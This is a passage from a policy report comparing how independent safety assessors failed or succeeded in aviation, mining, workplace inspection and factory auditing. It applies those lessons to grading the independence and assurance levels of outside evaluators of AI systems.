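Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification followed the rules, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). This point about compliance counts against the rules even if the committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, were inclined to be hard on a regulator run by a Republican administration. If an aircraft with this flaw could comply, an assessor who checked only compliance could have approved it honestly. The Illinois audit of AI developers has the same weakness.

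### What Congress changed about delegation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve individual representatives instead of leaving the choice to the manufacturer, and to give them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Managers who put undue pressure on these representatives can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command.

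The law created an expert panel to review delegation, and panel members presented their final report to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in 2024. They found that Boeing had made the representatives who assessed its work somewhat more independent by reorganizing their management, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing's managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

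This is more direct evidence than exists for the Nimrod reforms, because the panel interviewed employees and looked for the specific problem that the law was meant to fix. But it isn't evidence about crashes. In January 2024, before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. Since the fault was in production rather than the certified design, the accident shows that fixing one kind of assessment can leave others weak, not that the new certification rules failed.

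The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. After the crashes it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume for some of them, with FAA inspectors doing the work in alternate weeks. This arrangement could also reveal weaknesses in Boeing's checks, if the FAA's inspectors consistently find more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs. AI companies and outside evaluators could divide routine tests in the same way.

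### Brumadinho: a dam that auditors declared stable

On January 25, 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and released a flood of mining waste that killed 270 people. Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, owned the dam. Four months earlier, the German company TÜV SÜD, which is separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified that the dam was safe.

Brazil had required such declarations twice a year since 2017, after a collapse at another mine killed 19 people. The mining company hired and paid the auditors. They could inspect the dam, study measurements of water pressure and calculate how close the dam was to failing.

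The assessors of the Brumadinho dam had enough expertise to find the problem, but they still issued the stability declaration. In March 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary reported trouble with the dam's drainage, and its employees noticed during an inspection that the dam fell short of the required stability factors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. TÜV SÜD denies the allegations against it. Almost 1,200 people affected by the collapse have joined legal action against the company in Germany, according to The Brazilian Report.

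A stability factor is the strength of a dam divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. The auditors calculated 1.09 for the most dangerous kind of failure, in which wet waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Outside experts whom Vale had consulted recommended at least 1.3. The dam therefore had a margin of 9% instead of the recommended 30%, and measurement errors could easily make the calculated factor wrong by 9%.

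The SEC (2022) alleged in a complaint that Vale had manipulated several dam safety audits since 2016 and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. According to the complaint, Vale removed auditors who refused to go along and pressured others. It allegedly offered one auditor lucrative contracts for declaring dams stable, as long as Vale agreed to long-term repairs that both sides knew could not remove the immediate danger. *Brumadinho won’t break Vale, but the piper still hasn’t been fully paid* reports that the SEC also accused Vale of knowingly using unreliable laboratory data.

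Vale settled the case in 2023 for $55.9 million, so no court ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the failure was a lack of independence, and Brumadinho shows more clearly than the other three cases how a client can use its power to choose assessors. It also shows that banning fees that depend on the result isn't enough, because a company can offer the reward through another contract. California's conflict test for AI auditors covers such contracts, but the Illinois ban might not. Bad laboratory data would also have weakened access, because auditors can't judge a dam correctly from false measurements of its strength.

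### What happened to other dams

By April 2019, weeks after a dam collapse killed 270 people, more than 50 Brazilian dams lacked a valid stability declaration, and the mining regulator stopped their operations. Few of these dams can have weakened much in the six months since the previous round of declarations. Auditors and owners had probably become unwilling to sign for dams they would have approved before the collapse. Some may have become too cautious, but this suggests that many earlier declarations depended on how much risk the signatory was prepared to accept.

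Brazil also banned dams of the type that collapsed, in which the owner raises the wall in stages on top of the waste behind it. A 2020 law set a deadline of February 2022 for dismantling the existing ones, and most owners missed it. Removing a dangerous dam protects people even if every auditor is dishonest, so it is a stronger safeguard than better audits. But removing dams also makes it harder to tell whether better audits have helped.

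Mining companies, investors and the United Nations Environment Programme published a global standard for dams that hold mine waste in August 2020. It calls for an independent safety review every five years of the dams whose collapse could do the most harm. A contractor can't review the same dam twice in a row, and must certify in writing that it follows good practice on conflicts of interest. Rotation makes it harder for an owner to reward a lenient reviewer with the next review. But the owner still chooses the new reviewer, and the standard is voluntary.

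Serious dam failures are so rare that a few years without one would not show that these rules work. A better early test would be to compare the stability factors that successive reviewers calculate for the same dam. Large differences would suggest that some reviewers were too lenient or too strict.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who chose the assessor | From a separate organization? | What the assessor knew | Main failure |
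|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | The ministry that ran the aircraft | Yes | Little, because it had not read the reports | Carelessness and an unclear role |
| PIP | The manufacturer | Yes | No proof that it knew of the fraud | Scope and access |
| 737 MAX | The manufacturer, under powers from the regulator | No | Some representatives knew of problems | Independence |
| Brumadinho | The dam's owner | Yes | Allegedly, that the dam fell short | Independence |

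No single reform would have prevented all four disasters. Surprise visits might have exposed PIP's fraud, but the Brumadinho auditors already knew most of what such visits would have revealed. An outside organization might have spoken up about MCAS, but the Nimrod had an outside adviser and still crashed. None of the four assessors seems to have failed mainly because its staff lacked technical ability, though QinetiQ's poorly briefed representative comes closest. Frontier AI may be different, because even skilled evaluators often miss flaws that researchers have planted.

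The cases can't show how often assessors fail, because only failures were chosen. Suppose assessors review 1,000 dangerous designs and stop 950, and the other 50 cause accidents. Investigators will find a failed assessor behind every accident, just as they would if assessors had stopped only 100 designs and the other 900 had caused accidents. The cases also don't show that outside assessors do worse than insiders, even though three of the four failures involved outsiders. If outside organizations did 90% of all comparable assessments, three out of four would be slightly fewer than expected.

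## Whether qualified, independent assessment has made industries safer

Investigations of disasters explain how assessors failed, but not whether industries would be more dangerous without assessors. Answering that requires comparing companies that had qualified, independent assessors with similar companies that did not. Hardly anyone has done this for functional safety. Researchers have studied ordinary workplace safety much more thoroughly, with encouraging results, but few of their studies isolate the effect of an assessor's competence or independence.

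### Why falling accident rates can't settle the question

Supporters of functional safety standards often point to aviation, where software has an excellent safety record. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway of NASA accept that record but argue that nobody knows how much the standards contributed to it.

The effect of assessment is hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. Airliners gained systems that warn pilots who are about to fly into the ground, and these save lives no matter who assessed the software. Reporting changes too. Levine's 2012 testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gives an example. In the late 1980s, the workplace safety regulator fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large factories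 reported then more than doubled. The increase presumably came largely from more complete reporting.

Careful developers may also be more likely to follow a standard and to build safe products. Several people at the 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software even without the standards. Where a regulator expects a whole industry to follow a standard, there is no unassessed group for comparison.

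Serious accidents are also so rare that simply counting them reveals little. If 2,000 chemical plants each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident every year, the industry could expect two in a decade, or one if better assessors halved the risk. But even at the old level of risk, there would be a 41% chance of at most one accident in a decade, so a decade with a single accident would be weak evidence of improvement.

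People also disagree about what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway list four possibilities:

- It limits how wrong people can be about a system's safety.
- It prevents particular mistakes.
- It makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out.
- It gives certifiers the power to block unsafe systems or demand better ones.

The fourth depends more on the assessor than on the text of the standard. A skilled assessor could use even a vague standard to stop a dangerous product that a poor assessor could approve under an excellent standard.

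One test proposed at the workshop would check whether systems built to higher integrity levels contain fewer dangerous faults. It would require fault records that companies are reluctant to release because competitors or people suing them could use the information.

### Where control systems go wrong

Britain's workplace safety regulator analyzed 34 incidents involving control systems in HSE's *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes by phase of the system's life:

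| Phase | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

These figures can't show that functional safety standards work, although people sometimes cite them in support of the standards. The analysis dates from 1995, three years before the first edition of IEC 61508, and it includes no systems that ran safely.

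The figures are more useful for deciding what assessors should examine. An assessor who checks only whether a system matches its specification would miss the largest group of causes. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has this limitation because it takes the safety requirements from a separate analysis. An assessor who visits only before start-up can't catch the 20% of failures that came from later changes.

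### Two tests of independent software checks

In a NASA-funded study that came closer to an experiment, two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had an independent team to verify and validate its work. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a Virginia Tech technical report, states that the group with the independent team found its faults earlier and took significantly less time to fix them. Its finished software was also substantially more robust. Arthur, Gröner and colleagues published the work as *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (1999).

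The comparison is weak because it had only one group of each kind. Some programmers are much better than others, and recording hundreds of faults from two groups doesn't correct for that. Even if the independent team had made no difference, its group would have had about an even chance of producing the better software.

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got the opposite result when it used independent verification and validation on two medium-size flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar past projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the method neither helped the development process nor improved the product. This comparison is also weak, because it covers only four projects and the staff or tools may have changed between the earlier and later ones.

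Neither study measured accidents. They also can't separate the value of independence from that of extra labor, because a project with an independent team has more people looking for faults. A better experiment would use at least a dozen projects, give each the same number of extra testers, and have half of those testers report to the project's manager and half to someone else.

### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

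Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the selected firms with 409 similar firms that were not selected. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries.

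Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Both estimates carry considerable uncertainty, with 95% confidence intervals (converted from the logarithmic scale) of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and Levine and colleagues found no evidence that the inspections reduced jobs or sales.

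The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed this study and rated its evidence as only "moderate". That rating is better supported than Levine's statement to Congress that the study was a randomized controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to select the comparison firms themselves. Still, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

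The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), later ran a real lottery for inspections. Each year it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones it would visit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Over the year of the lottery and the next three, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work than those not chosen. For the roughly 80% that inspectors visited, the estimated reduction was 4%. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

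Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that the same program had a larger effect, reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 per inspection. The two estimates cover different periods, and the 4% figure does not adjust for workplaces that were not chosen in one lottery but were inspected later. By the fifth year, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces the lottery chose and 28% of the others, according to an appendix by Johnson and colleagues, so a simple comparison of the two groups understates the effect of an inspection. However, the researchers committed in advance to the analysis behind the smaller estimate, which protects it from selective analysis. A reduction of 4% to 9% therefore seems a fair summary.

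Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same program without using the lottery. OSHA put workplaces on its main list if their injury rates were above a cutoff, so the study compared workplaces just above and just below it, which should be similar. Being just above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points and the chance of a citation by 17.5 points. Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection reduced injuries leading to time off, restricted work or a job transfer by about 20% in the following calendar year. They found no effect in later years or on other injury measures. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) had used the same method with only one year of data in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*. They found a small effect that could be due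 to chance. The 20% estimate is therefore less certain than the lottery results.

Functional safety researchers could also use the cutoff method. A safety function with a permitted failure probability of 0.0011 falls in SIL 2, while one with 0.0009 falls in SIL 3 and may need a more independent assessor. The risks are nearly the same, so fewer later faults at SIL 3 would suggest that the stricter rules help. But the engineering requirements also become stricter at SIL 3, so researchers could not attribute the improvement to the assessor alone.

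The inspection studies have a similar limitation. Employers do not choose or pay OSHA's inspectors, who arrive unannounced and can have the employer fined. The studies compare being inspected with not being inspected, and none varied the inspectors' independence or skill.

### Firms certified to a safety standard

OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for safety management systems. It required firms to adopt certain processes, not to achieve a low injury rate. Employers chose whether to seek certification, so this evidence applies more closely to the voluntary schemes now common in AI.

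*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) used certification records from 1995 to 2016 to compare certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses. After accounting for this, the researchers estimate that certification reduced cases by a further 20%. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found better safety performance after certification among 211 listed American manufacturers.

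BSI, which sells certification, overstated the first of these results by calling it conclusive proof. Viswanathan and colleagues could match workplaces only on characteristics they had data about, and a company might seek certification just after hiring a better safety manager, who would have reduced injuries anyway. The sample was also fairly small, at roughly 300 certified workplaces.

Schemes that admit only firms with good safety records are even harder to evaluate. Levine discusses an American program that requires members to have injury rates below their industry's average. If 100 average firms adopted the program's methods and the methods had no effect, some firms' injury rates would still fall by chance, and only those firms could join. The members would then have low injury rates and a record of improvement that the program did not cause. An AI certification that excluded developers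 with recent incidents would have the same problem.

The gap between the 20% for certification and the 4% to 9% for inspections also doesn't establish that assessors work better when companies hire them. The certified firms had volunteered and adopted a whole management system, while OSHA picked some of the most dangerous workplaces in the country and visited most of them once.

### Which factory auditors find more

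Many clothing, toy and electronics brands pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked emergency exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

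The study is unusually relevant because it covers both competence and independence. It compares different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. The auditing company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader. The best auditors are therefore less likely to have been sent to the worst factories.

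| Difference between audits | Violations found |
|---|---|
| Best-trained team member has taken one more in-house course | 0.14 more |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Audit is unannounced | No clear difference |

Seven more courses were therefore associated with about one more violation per audit. The courses taught specific skills, such as spotting a manipulated payroll, and seem to have mattered more than general education. But 87% of the teams had nobody with a master's degree, so the study is not strong evidence that advanced degrees are useless.

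More experienced teams also found more violations, though each additional year helped less and the benefit leveled off after roughly nine years. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would find about 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year.

By these numbers, replacing a returning auditor with an equally experienced newcomer might raise the number of violations found by 4%. A much less experienced newcomer would probably find fewer violations than the returning auditor. Rotating auditors is therefore worthwhile only if enough experienced people are available.

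The study's main weakness is that nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. Short and colleagues treat an audit as better if it lists more violations. That is reasonable for blocked exits, but some auditors may just be quicker to record trivial faults. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by repeating the auditors' measurements.

### Finding more flaws, fixing them and preventing harm

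Finding more flaws, fixing more flaws and preventing more injuries are separate results, though people often treat them as one. A large improvement in the first can lead to a much smaller improvement in the third. Suppose a plant has 20 equally dangerous flaws. An assessor finds 8 and the company fixes half of those, leaving 16. A better assessor finds 10, which is 25% more, and the company again fixes half, leaving 15. The danger is then only about 6% lower, and it would hardly be lower at all if the two additional flaws were trivial.

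There is some evidence on when suppliers fix the problems that audits find. In *Improving working conditions in global supply chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2020) found that suppliers improved more when auditors were highly trained, especially if the monitoring was cooperative. Suppliers also improved more when they faced a greater risk of exposure and their buyers were sensitive to it. Improvement after an audit therefore depends partly on who will learn of the results.

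But the evidence of improvement comes from the audits themselves. In the 2016 study, auditors found 2.8 fewer violations in a factory's fourth audit than in its first. The factory may have fixed the problems, or its managers may have learned what auditors look for and how to hide it.

The table grades the evidence on each result, including the Gujarat experiment.

| Result | Competence | Independence |
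|---|---|---|
| Assessors find or report more flaws | Moderate: training and experience among factory auditors | Strong: Gujarat, with support from factory audits and bond ratings |
| Companies fix more flaws | Weak: suppliers with highly trained auditors improved more | Moderate: plants in Gujarat polluted less |
| Fewer people get hurt | No direct evidence | Indirect: inspections by an independent regulator reduced injuries |

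The evidence for independence is stronger than the evidence for competence, mainly because of the randomized experiment in Gujarat, though independence doesn't explain all of that experiment's results. Competence could matter as much as independence, or more, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned more and less competent assessors and then counted injuries.

### What carries over to AI

The percentages from workplace inspections do not apply to AI. OSHA's inspectors look for familiar hazards, such as missing guards on machines, and can check what they see against detailed rules. AI evaluators have few such rules, and the harms that worry them most may never have happened before. Inspections could be much less effective for AI, or much more effective if developers have serious flaws that are easy to fix.

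The finding about training probably carries over better, because it concerns how people learn to notice problems. It supports requiring AI assessors to have specific training in elicitation or in tracing records, but it doesn't support accepting a PhD as a substitute. The finding about returning auditors may also apply to evaluators who spend months inside a company, but what they learn about a complicated system would far outweigh a 4% loss.

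When there are too few assessors to assess everything, choosing at random can help show whether assessment improves safety. OSHA used a lottery because its offices could not inspect every workplace on their lists, and this later gave researchers a fair comparison between inspected and uninspected workplaces. Governments could do the same with AI. If 40 model updates a year were too minor to require outside testing, and a government institute had time to test 20 of them, it could pick those 20 at random and give developers a chance to fix what it found. It could then compare how many serious flaws people discovered in the tested and untested updates after release.

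Such an experiment could detect only a large effect. If the untested updates averaged five serious flaws each, they would have 100 in total. A fall to 50 among the tested updates would be obvious, but a fall to 91, which would match the larger estimate for workplace inspections, could not be distinguished from chance in one year. The experiment would also measure only fairly common problems, such as ways around a model's safeguards. For catastrophes, researchers would have to rely on the first two results: whether assessors find dangerous flaws, including planted ones, and whether developers fix them.

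## How independence requirements could be graded for AI

Independence makes assessors more likely to report what they find, but independent assessors are expensive and scarce, and often know less about the system. Sending a government team to check a shop's chatbot would be wasteful, but it would be reckless to let a developer's own staff make the final decision on a model that could help someone attack a power grid. For cases in between, functional safety standards set the required level of independence mainly by safety integrity level (SIL). AI has no equivalent, so a grading rule has to be based on something else.

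### What could replace a safety integrity level

A SIL sets a target for how rarely a safety function may fail. Nobody can yet estimate how often a model's safeguards will fail against attackers who keep inventing new approaches, so a similar target for AI would mean little. Independence requirements could instead be graded by the severity of possible harm, measured dangerous capability, how widely people use the system, or how new the technology is.

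Severity is the most natural basis for grading independence requirements. IEC 61508 already grades part of its independence rules by consequences, and *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, suggests that the riskiest AI systems may need independent evaluation. But severity is a matter of judgment. Most people would put a shop's chatbot in the same broad category, but they might disagree about a frontier model, since some expect catastrophes and others fairly modest harm.

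Tests of dangerous capabilities can narrow this disagreement, and they are the closest thing we now have to a measurement of risk. But a score shows only what the testers got the model to do, and it is imprecise. Suppose the strictest grade starts at 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 18 out of 40, or 45%. Its true success rate could plausibly be about 30% to 60%. A cautious rule would use the upper end of that range and apply the strictest grade.

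The number of users is easy to count but a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because one criminal group with a capable model could do more damage than 50 million people asking for recipes. User numbers are more useful for assessing small or rare harms that add up.

Novelty has no unit of measurement, but regulators could make it more concrete with a few yes-or-no questions. Has the developer switched to a new kind of model? Has it given the system new tools or permissions? Did the system score higher on a dangerous capability than any system the developer has released before?

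A workable rule would base the grade on the severity of possible harm, treat capability scores and user numbers as evidence about severity, and raise the grade of an unfamiliar system by one step. Developers should not have the final say on their own grade, for the same reason that the car standard is strictest about who reviews the hazard analysis. A regulator could confirm every frontier developer's grade and check a random sample of the low grades that other companies give themselves.

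### How assurance levels differ from independence

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. AALs look like SILs but differ in what they grade.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a little internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
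| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' internals; safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

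At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant to withstand even a well-funded attempt to cheat. It could be used, for example, if the United States and China needed to verify each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

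Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of that year with enough investment, and that the two higher levels might be feasible in 2027.

Independence is only one criterion for these levels. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts, AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and less reliance on any one client, and at AAL-3 someone other than the developer has to pay. A very independent assessor can still provide little assurance. For example, a government institute that queries a model for three weeks reaches AAL-1 at best. A rule therefore has to specify both who does the assessment and how deeply they look.

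Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, offer an actual scale of independence for audits of AI agents:

- Grade 0: the agent or its operators review their own work.
- Grade 1: a second team in the same organization and reporting line does the review.
- Grade 2: the company hires a separate organization.
- Grade 3: someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

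They also grade whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence without detection. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator's auditor uses the developer's model to analyze the agent's own account of what it did, the audit gets grade 0.

The reason for grading the tools comes from functional safety, where engineers estimate the share of a component's failures whose cause would also disable its backup. IEC 61508 puts this share at roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronics, depending on the design. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that it could be as high as 46% for AI models, even models from different companies. They base this on an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges were rating text, not auditing,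 so the 46% figure is only a rough guide.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model, an internal team with different AI tools and tamper-proof evidence catches and reports 56% of the faults the agent missed, averaged over four types of fault. An outside firm that uses the developer's model family catches and reports 29%. Both results follow from assumed numbers, but they show how a rule based only on who employs the assessor could favor the worse audit.

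### Internal audit

The option closest to the company is an internal audit function, a unit that checks the rest of the company and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a frontier developer could set one up.

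The best argument for internal audit is that internal auditors can examine a model long before its release, or one that the company never releases, without confidential information leaving the company. They also remember what managers promised to fix last year. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixed arrangement the most flexible, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. A company can also start with outside auditors, as the British bank Monzo did. It outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

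The main weakness of internal audit is that the auditors' careers and pay still depend on the company, even if they report to the board. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* notes that internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones and suit many companies, but are unlikely to be sufficient. Internal auditors who come from a safety team may also check controls they helped design, so they need a cooling-off period too.

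### Hired and assigned third parties

Hiring a third party is usually the quickest way for a developer to get outside expertise. If only a few people know how to test for a particular danger, the developer can approach them directly. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the benefits as confirming safety claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing the developer's own expertise.

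Fathom, a group that advocates licensed verifiers, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* to keep the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. Licensing would exclude the worst testers, but in the competitive market that Fathom wants, a developer could presumably still choose the most lenient licensed tester.

Assignment removes the developer's choice of assessor. An assigned assessor who wants more work has to satisfy whoever makes the appointments, who has more reason than the developer to want a thorough report. As with the proposed clearinghouse, the main weakness is that the assessor may know less about the developer's technology, and there may be few firms to choose from. A public tendering process could also be slow.

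### Public bodies

In 2024, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. They derived three steps for deciding who should audit advanced AI:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm is severe or uncertain, the developer's claims are hard to verify, or the information is sensitive. For a critical audit, the developer should not choose the auditor.
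2. Consider efficiency. If there are many audits and little of the information is sensitive, private firms can do more of the work.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence, resources, competence and access best fit the first two answers.

For AI, they therefore divide the work by task. Public bodies should take part directly in tests of critical risks that require sensitive information or access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit governance and most security, and run simpler tests that only require querying the model.

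This division makes sense, but the evidence behind it is limited. Stein and colleagues recorded who conducts audits in each industry but did not measure whether the audits work. They rank aviation among the regimes with the most public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

The best case for a public body is that it needs no clients, can get security clearances and may have the legal power to demand access. Its main weakness is political pressure, as the American testing center, CAISI, demonstrates. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The previous appointee, Collin Burns, had lasted less than a week. The administration pushed him out over past work at Anthropic, a company it was in conflict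 with, according to a Washington Post report summarized by Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*. Past work at a developer is a legitimate concern, but a rule about it should apply to every developer, whether or not the government is in conflict with it.

In August, the center's parent department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). By November the center had been renamed CAISSI. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). None of this shows that anyone changed a test result, but a center in this position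 might struggle to publish a finding that embarrassed the government, even if it had no ties to any developer.

A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would help. Another idea is an industry-funded body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that industry funding creates its own conflicts of interest. It also notes that whether such a body would have guaranteed access to models or need each company's permission is undecided. For the most dangerous systems, using both a public body and a private assessor would be safer, because they face different pressures and are less likely to both stay silent about the same finding.

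### Three worked examples

The matrix below applies the rule suggested above to three invented systems. The minimums are illustrative and don't come from any law.

| System | Worst plausible harm | Minimum if familiar | Minimum if unfamiliar | What the team needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's chatbot | Lost money, leaked customer data | A colleague outside the project | Internal audit, or a hired third party if the shop has none | How to attack a chatbot; privacy and consumer law |
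| Medical triage tool | Deaths of patients | Hired third party | Assigned third party | Emergency medicine, statistics, AI evaluation, auditing |
| Frontier model with strong cyberattack skills | Failure of hospitals or power supplies | Assigned third party | Public body tests the model; assigned third party audits the company | Professional hacking, elicitation, model security, auditing |

When a shop's chatbot only answers questions about deliveries and returns, it is enough for a colleague who didn't build it to spend a day trying to make it reveal other customers' addresses or promise refunds the shop doesn't owe. The shop then lets the chatbot issue refunds and change account details by itself. The possible harm is still mostly financial, but the colleague's check is no longer enough because nobody at the shop has experience with AI agents that can spend its money.

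The triage tool decides which patients a doctor should see first. Suppose 200,000 people use it in a year, and 2,000 of them need urgent care. If an update lowers the share of urgent cases the tool recognizes from 97% to 95%, the tool misses 40 more of them a year. In a test with 100 urgent cases, that is about two more misses, which could easily be chance, so the assessment team needs a statistician as well as a doctor. If the developer replaces a familiar questionnaire with a language model that talks to patients, the minimum independence requirement rises from a hired third party to an assigned one.

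The law may require more than this. Stein and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration is directly involved in assessing complex medical devices, and that more than 70% of the staff on its auditing teams are technical specialists.

A new frontier model will nearly always count as unfamiliar. The more lenient cell is for minor updates, such as a cheaper version of a model that a public body has already tested. The public body would test a new model's hacking skills with the safeguards removed, while the assigned firm would check whether the developer protects the model from theft and follows its own release rules. Both should aim for at least AAL-2, and neither should rely mainly on the developer's own models as testing tools.

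Ghanem and Al-Bander also suggest provisional minimum grades. On their scale for who controls the auditor, the minimum is grade 1 for low-risk systems, grade 2 for high-risk ones and grade 3 for safety-critical ones, which is similar to the matrix. On their separate scale for the auditor's AI tools, grade 2 is enough even for safety-critical systems. Their tiers don't adjust for novelty, so a shop could give its chatbot control over refunds without needing a more independent assessor.

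### Too few qualified people

One objection is that there aren't enough assessors to carry this out. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* calls the field "dramatically under-resourced", and DSIT found that third-party firms make up only a small part of Britain's AI assurance market.

The shortage of assessors differs between the rows of the matrix. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Suppose six developers each release three major models a year, and a public body tests each model for four threats, with 12 people working for a month on each threat. That would take 864 person-months a year, or 72 full-time staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff, who would also design tests and supervise private auditors. Hundreds is a small number for a government,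 but few people have the necessary skills. There could be thousands of medical tools, and assessing them would take far more people, though with more common skills. If requirements are graded, a chatbot that only answers questions about deliveries doesn't have to be tested by a professional hacker, which leaves scarce experts free for the systems that need them.

A developer could second an engineer to a public institute for a year, with the institute paying the engineer's salary. The engineer could write new tests, train assessors and examine systems such as the triage tool, but should not work on the employer's models or have access to its rivals' secrets. People who leave a developer permanently could assess its models after a cooling-off period of perhaps 12 months. Stein and colleagues also suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies,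 with contracts agreed in advance so that they can start quickly.

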